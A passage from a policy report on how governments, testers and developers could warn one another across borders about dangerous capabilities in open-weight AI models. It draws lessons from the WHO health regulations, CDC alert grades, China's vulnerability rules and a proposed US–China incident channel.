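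In the United States, a finder would have to work with several offices. The health department is the natural lead, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed, because it pays for vaccines and stockpiles medicines, and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention works with public-health laboratories. The FBI has a specialist in weapons of mass destruction in each field office, and DNA suppliers already contact these specialists about suspicious orders. The finder should tell the FBI if they suspect a particular person, but the FBI can't prepare a vaccine. CAISI could try to confirm the result, though its GLM-5.2 assessment did not check whether the model's biology answers were correct.

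Britain's arrangement is simpler on paper. UK AISI has a team that studies chemical and biological misuse, and the UK Health Security Agency prepares for outbreaks. A finder in the EU would probably need to tell the AI Office about the model and tell either the Commission's health emergency department or the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control about the threat.

Hersman's proposed classified centre would start with biology, where there is relative agreement that risks are coming. Companies would report suspicious requests, dangerous model outputs and findings about capabilities to the centre, without identifying ordinary users. The centre could not use the information to punish the companies that supplied it, and companies reporting in good faith would get some protection from liability. Its staff would also judge whether publishing a given finding would help attackers, a question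 that occupied Microsoft's protein researchers for well over a year.

Her design suits companies that run their own models and employ people with security clearances. But the finder of a capability in open weights might be a university group with foreign students, and the developer might be in Beijing. Neither would fit easily into a classified centre, so the centre would also need an unclassified contact point where a finder could leave a short message and an expert with clearance could call back.

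Until something like that exists, a finder should contact a model tester and a health official on the same day and tell each about the other. Only the tester needs the method. Hersman also recommends that officials and AI companies rehearse crises together. One exercise should begin with an unknown researcher phoning on a Friday evening about a foreign model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

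## Will warnings be sent, and will they cross borders? Lessons from public health

A researcher who calls officials about a dangerous capability in a foreign model is asking them to pass an alarming, unconfirmed report to another country. Health officials have shared such reports about diseases for decades, under rules that almost every government has accepted. Some countries have followed those rules even when doing so harmed them, while others have been slow to report or stayed silent. Their record is probably the best guide to whether governments and AI companies would warn each other.

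### How a country reports an outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. The first version, from 1969, covered six diseases, and later revisions cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A government that discovered a dangerous new disease therefore had no legal duty to report it. The 2005 version covers any event that could become an international emergency, even if its cause is unknown.

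Each country has a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The full text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sets these deadlines:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an urgent report | National health officials | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO of a possible international emergency | The focal point | 24 hours after the assessment |
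| Answer WHO's questions about an unofficial report | The country concerned | 24 hours for a first reply |
| Report signs of a risk that began abroad, such as an infected traveller | The country that finds them | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
| Try to agree on whether there is an emergency | WHO's director-general and the country | 48 hours |

Officials decide what to report by answering four questions, which appear in Annex 2 of the regulations:

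1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country that answers "yes" to at least two of the questions must notify WHO. For a few diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human flu, it must report even a single case without going through the questions. The guidance lets a country answer "yes" to the first question when few or no people have fallen ill, provided the danger is significant. The country can answer "yes" to the fourth simply because foreign officials or journalists have started asking about the event.

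Countries can also speak to WHO before they are certain. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British focal point gets approval from the health department and notifies WHO within 24 hours of confirming a listed disease. If doctors strongly suspect the disease but have no laboratory result, the focal point may discuss the case with WHO.

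WHO can take reports from doctors, news sites and other sources without waiting for a government to come forward, and it can ask the country to verify them. If the country refuses help and the danger is large enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows.

WHO confidentially shares information that other governments need, but it normally withholds a country's own notification from them at first. It stops withholding the notification if it declares an emergency, if it confirms that the disease has crossed borders, if there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or if the threat to travel and trade calls for immediate international controls. WHO may tell the public once news of the event is out and people need a reliable account.

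WHO's director-general decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", with advice from a committee of experts. The affected country can object but has no veto. A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless it renews them.

### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

Countries amended the regulations in 2024, partly because of what went wrong during Covid-19. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name a national authority to coordinate how the rules are carried out. They also require WHO to work to remove barriers to vaccines and other supplies. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the amended text took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 countries.

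A government can delay the start of its 24-hour notification deadline by continuing to assess the event. The United States, India and New Zealand proposed requiring officials to finish the four-question assessment within 48 hours of the focal point receiving the information, according to a compilation of draft amendments (WHO, 2023). The final article on notification has no such limit. The 48 hours appear only in an annex on what each country's health system must be able to do.

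The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. The US health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claims they would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. WHO's director-general replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" and that American negotiators had helped write the amendments, according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*. On lockdowns, the amended text supports WHO, because it defines both temporary and standing recommendations as non-binding advice.

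The United States then left WHO on 22 January 2026. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that the country has withdrawn its staff and funding and is shifting to working directly with individual countries on health. It is less clear whether the older regulations still bind the United States, since countries outside WHO can be parties to them. If Washington won't accept an international body with authority over disease reports, it is very unlikely to accept one for AI.

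### What happened when countries reported, and when they didn't

SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, began spreading in southern China in November 2002. China told WHO about it on 11 February 2003. Ten days later an infected doctor checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. In April a retired military surgeon in Beijing revealed that hospitals there had far more SARS patients than officials admitted, and the government dismissed its health minister. SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. The outbreak helped persuade countries to accept the broader rules of 2005.

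Those rules worked only partly for Covid-19. WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the local health commission's website, not from China's focal point. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, although the rules set a limit of 24 hours. The right to ask still mattered, because WHO didn't have to wait for China to report the outbreak. The expert committee split on 22 and 23 January over whether to declare an emergency, and WHO declared one on 30 January.

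South Africa followed the rules when it told WHO about a new coronavirus variant on 24 November 2021. WHO named the variant Omicron two days later. By then Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travellers from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. South Africa's government called this "akin to punishing" the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples they had collected before South Africa's notice, so the variant was already spreading outside the region the bans targeted.

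Emily Chan and colleagues found that, among outbreaks WHO had verified, the typical time between an outbreak's start and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The new rules took effect only in 2007, so the internet and better laboratories probably account for much of the improvement. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found that during the 2013–2016 Ebola epidemic, nearly a third of the countries whose policies they could trace restricted travellers more than WHO recommended. A government deciding whether to report an outbreak can therefore expect some of its neighbours to ignore the rules.

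South Africa suffered for reporting honestly, but the finder of a dangerous AI capability is often not the developer. CAISI lost nothing by reporting on GLM-5.3, and Amazon's report about Fable hurt Anthropic, not Amazon. This makes outsiders more willing to report than a country with an outbreak would be, but it also makes developers less willing to look, because a developer that expects a ban if it finds something can avoid running the test.

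### Grading a message by what the reader should do

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sends urgent messages through its Health Alert Network to state and local health departments, which pass them on to hospitals and clinics. Each message has a grade that shows how soon a doctor should act. The same grades could work for warnings about open-weight models, and the last column gives imaginary examples.

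| Grade | What it means | Example for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Health Alert | Needs immediate action or attention | Criminals are using the model to attack a named program: install the patch today |
| Health Advisory | Important information about a specific situation; may not need immediate action | Testers confirm that the model can build browser attacks: install updates within two days |
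| Health Update | New information about a known situation; unlikely to need immediate action | A second laboratory has repeated the result |
| Info Service | General information, not an emergency | The gap between open and closed models has narrowed |

This kind of grade avoids an argument about how dangerous the model is in general. Two institutes might disagree about whether the model is four or five months behind the best closed models and still agree that hospitals should install browser updates this week.

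The CDC can also act before it understands a threat. On 8 January 2020 it sent an advisory about an outbreak of pneumonia of unknown cause in Wuhan and asked doctors to check whether patients with severe respiratory illness had been there. Most doctors could do this in a minute. An advisory about a suspected AI capability could similarly ask security teams for one quick check, such as how many of their computers run an outdated browser, while testers try to confirm the finding.

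Most local health departments already know which hospitals and clinics to contact, whereas nobody has a comparable list of everyone an AI model capable of hacking might threaten.

### The four questions applied to GLM-5.3

Annex 2 needs only small changes to cover AI. Its four questions would become: Could the capability help someone cause serious harm despite existing defences? Does it go beyond what earlier open-weight models could do or what the developer expected? Can people in other countries get the model? Might other governments ban it or punish its developer? The table compares GLM-5.3 with two earlier models.

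| Question | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious? | No: stayed below OpenAI's High threshold even after hostile training | Doubtful: strongest open model, but took few attacks to the highest level | Yes: more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for building attacks |
| Unusual or unexpected? | No: close to rival open models | Doubtful: the gap with closed models had already been narrowing | Yes: grew faster than Z.ai expected |
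| Spreads across borders? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions likely? | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes" answers | 1 | 2, with 2 doubtful | 4 |

GLM-5.3 passes easily. The second answer seems right even though Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws. Some improvement was expected, but the company said its size was a surprise, and Annex 2 counts an outbreak as unusual if cases turn out more severe than expected.

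Z.ai effectively gave public notice when it announced the model on 14 August. A formal rule would mainly have made that notice earlier. Experts had already reviewed the flaws that Z.ai's models had found, so the company probably knew about the ability well before the announcement. If the 24 hours had started when its staff first judged the ability serious, foreign software makers might have had several more weeks' notice.

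GLM-5.2 shows a flaw in the adapted test. It qualifies because anyone can download it and because Washington had already restricted its developer, but neither fact shows that the model is dangerous. Any open-weight model from a sanctioned company would also qualify, even one with no dangerous abilities. A better rule would require a "yes" to the first question and either an unexpected ability or defenders in several countries who run the software at risk. GLM-5.3 would still qualify and gpt-oss would not. Whether GLM-5.2 qualified would depend on how severe testers judged it to be.

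The fourth question is worth dropping. In public health, it lets WHO speak out early against unjustified bans, but no organization could do that for an AI developer. Keeping the question would let a government make a rival's model notifiable by threatening to ban it.

WHO's confidentiality protection for a country's notification ends once the disease has crossed borders. Open weights cross borders within hours of release, so under the same rule governments would get the finding almost immediately. Public notices would still leave out the elicitation method, since WHO publishes only what people need.

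### Where the comparison breaks down

AI testers have no equivalent of the case definitions that doctors share, which list the symptoms and laboratory results that count as a case of a disease. UK AISI's two test methods gave different estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models, and Japan's AI Safety Institute got very different scores for GLM-5.3 when it changed the software settings. An agreed definition would have to specify the test, the settings, the number of attempts and the score that counts. Someone would also have to revise it every few months, because models improve and may memorise published answers.

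A 48-hour assessment could give only a crude first judgement, since even the short official assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. A focal point could report one unconfirmed test result, much as the British office may discuss a suspected case with WHO.

No international body has the right to ask a government about a model. If Moonshot ignores a finder's message, nobody can require China to reply within a day. The health regulations require WHO to pass a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency if it involves nuclear material, but there is no AI agency to receive reports about models.

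A government might be able to take a biological finding to WHO itself. The regulations define an event as a disease outbreak or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and a model that could guide people through making a virus might fit those words. The drafters almost certainly had nothing like this in mind, and WHO's tools are built for tracing patients. But a government can consult WHO about an event when it lacks enough information to answer the four questions, and a quiet consultation would have little downside.

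The most important difference is that an outbreak normally hurts its country of origin first, so that country has its own reasons to act. A model that helps hackers may do most of its damage far from its developer, and the developer's government may regard the damage as a rival's problem. The duty to report signs of a risk that began abroad is therefore a closer match for open weights than the duty to report one's own outbreak. Under such a duty, the country whose testers found the ability would have to report it.

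China and the United States share a strong interest in protecting software from attack. Both rely on the Linux kernel. Chinese companies cannot use Mythos Preview to repair their products, and a criminal with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 can attack a hospital in Wuhan as easily as one in Ohio.

### What a developer gains or loses by warning

A developer that warns people about its own released model risks a ban. The US government had put Z.ai on its list of restricted companies long before GLM-5.3. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks, but named no attack, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced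 chips that week. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that a warning would give the US evidence for another restriction.

Developers can also benefit from sending cyber warnings, because a warning advertises what their model can do. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said 53 of its findings were already public and thousands more were under embargo while it notified the affected projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Developers are therefore likely to exaggerate cyber abilities at least as often as they hide them.

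Developers have no such commercial reason to disclose a biological capability, because announcing that a model helps beginners grow a virus would not win customers. They are much more likely to stay silent, so governments should rely more on their own tests of open-weight models in biology than on developers coming forward.

A developer's lawyers may worry that a warning proves the company knew about the danger, but American courts can also hold a seller liable for staying silent after a sale. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many judges follow, liability depends on whether the seller knew of a substantial risk, whether it could identify the people at risk and reach them with a warning they could act on, and whether the risk justified the effort of warning them. The developer of an open-weight model would find it hard to identify the people at risk, which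 weakens any case against it. Courts have also not settled whether a free download counts as a product.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 model under the MIT licence. The licence disclaims all liability, but a hospital that never downloaded the model has not accepted those terms. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts will have to decide how that exemption applies to companies that give away weights and sell hosting.

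Legally protecting developers that report dangerous capabilities would help more than threatening those that don't. If a prompt report could not be used in court against the developer that made it, the developer's lawyers would have less reason to advise silence. The protection should cover the report but leave the company responsible for careless testing before release.

### What the companies have promised

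Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 says the company will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable certain catastrophes and cannot be made safe, and will not release one that would significantly help someone cause them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 commits the company to having safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, and to publishing test results with major releases. Both documents focus on the decision to release, and neither version promises to alert software makers, health agencies or foreign governments if somebody finds a dangerous capability in weights that are already public.

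Z.ai comes closer on paper, since the risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI calls for responses across the ecosystem when a released model becomes too dangerous. But the framework is general guidance for developers and gives no deadline or list of people to call. Z.ai also promises to notify affected projects about individual flaws, but not about a model's general ability to find them.

All three companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu. Signatories agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". If an American company finds a dangerous capability in a Chinese model, or the reverse, its home government would have to pass the information on for it to reach the other country.

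A company could make a useful promise in one sentence: "If we learn that a model we have released can do any of the things on this list, we will tell these named organisations within three days, whoever made the discovery." It could do so without admitting that any current model is dangerous. The last clause matters most because it covers messages from outsiders such as Mindgard.

### China's rule on software flaws

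China's rules for software flaws suggest how it might handle a report about an AI capability. The rules, in force since September 2021, require companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers may not exaggerate a flaw, publish tools for exploiting it, or normally disclose it before the maker has a fix. They also may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker.

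Supporters can fairly say that much of this resembles coordinated disclosure, since the maker hears first and nobody publishes an attack tool. But the fear that intelligence agencies will see the reports early has some basis. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced routes by which those reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

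The Log4j case showed how the rule affects people who find flaws. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found one in Log4j and, as most security researchers would have advised, privately told the Apache project, which maintains the software. China's industry ministry later suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Chinese engineers who find something alarming now have a good reason to tell Beijing first.

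Under this rule, Z.ai can tell the Linux project about a flaw in Linux, because the project makes the product, but it cannot send the same unpublished details to CISA or CERT/CC. The rule as written probably doesn't forbid telling a foreign government that GLM-5.3 is good at finding flaws. That describes the model's ability rather than a particular flaw, though a cautious company would still ask the ministry first.

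The rule has not ended public disclosure of flaws in Chinese products. Mosk found that Chinese firms published more flaws in their own products after Project Glasswing began, and that foreign researchers can publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the maker's cooperation. They can do the same with a released Chinese model, since they can download and test it.

### The network of institutes and the US–China channel

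Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, founded an international network of government testing institutes in 2024. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in testing, according to AISI. Britain has also signed an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings.

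The network could write the missing case definition, since comparing test methods is already its job. It could also keep a list of people at each institute who can be reached at weekends. Its members have published no commitment to warn one another about a dangerous capability, but the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that two of them can work together within a week.

The United States and China have been trying to set up their own channel for longer. They first discussed AI dangers at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials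 naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

On 20 September the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, LB.ua reported. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents and expected to exchange model-testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*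 (2026).

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen produced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI, but even that appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

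The channel will probably cover only incidents, which is a bigger problem for capability warnings than its missing details. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A capability that nobody has yet used is not an incident, so the channel could carry no warning about a model like GLM-5.3 until somebody had used it to do damage. Most domestic reporting laws leave the same gap.

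Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a shared threshold. This makes sense for closed models, because the company may be the only one to see an accident. The governments could start with open-weight models, which both can test without any company's help. Sharing a test result on these models also gives away unusually little, since the other side already has the model.

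The two governments could agree to exchange a short message whenever an open-weight model from any country scores above a fixed threshold on a test. The message would name the model, the test and the kind of software at risk, but leave out the method. American developers publish weights too, so both governments would have to report their own countries' models. Bessent's department already runs Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and could pass a Chinese message to American software makers the same day. Beijing would need an equivalent office to warn Chinese companies, and each government would have to assure the other that it would not give the finding to its intelligence service before warning companies.
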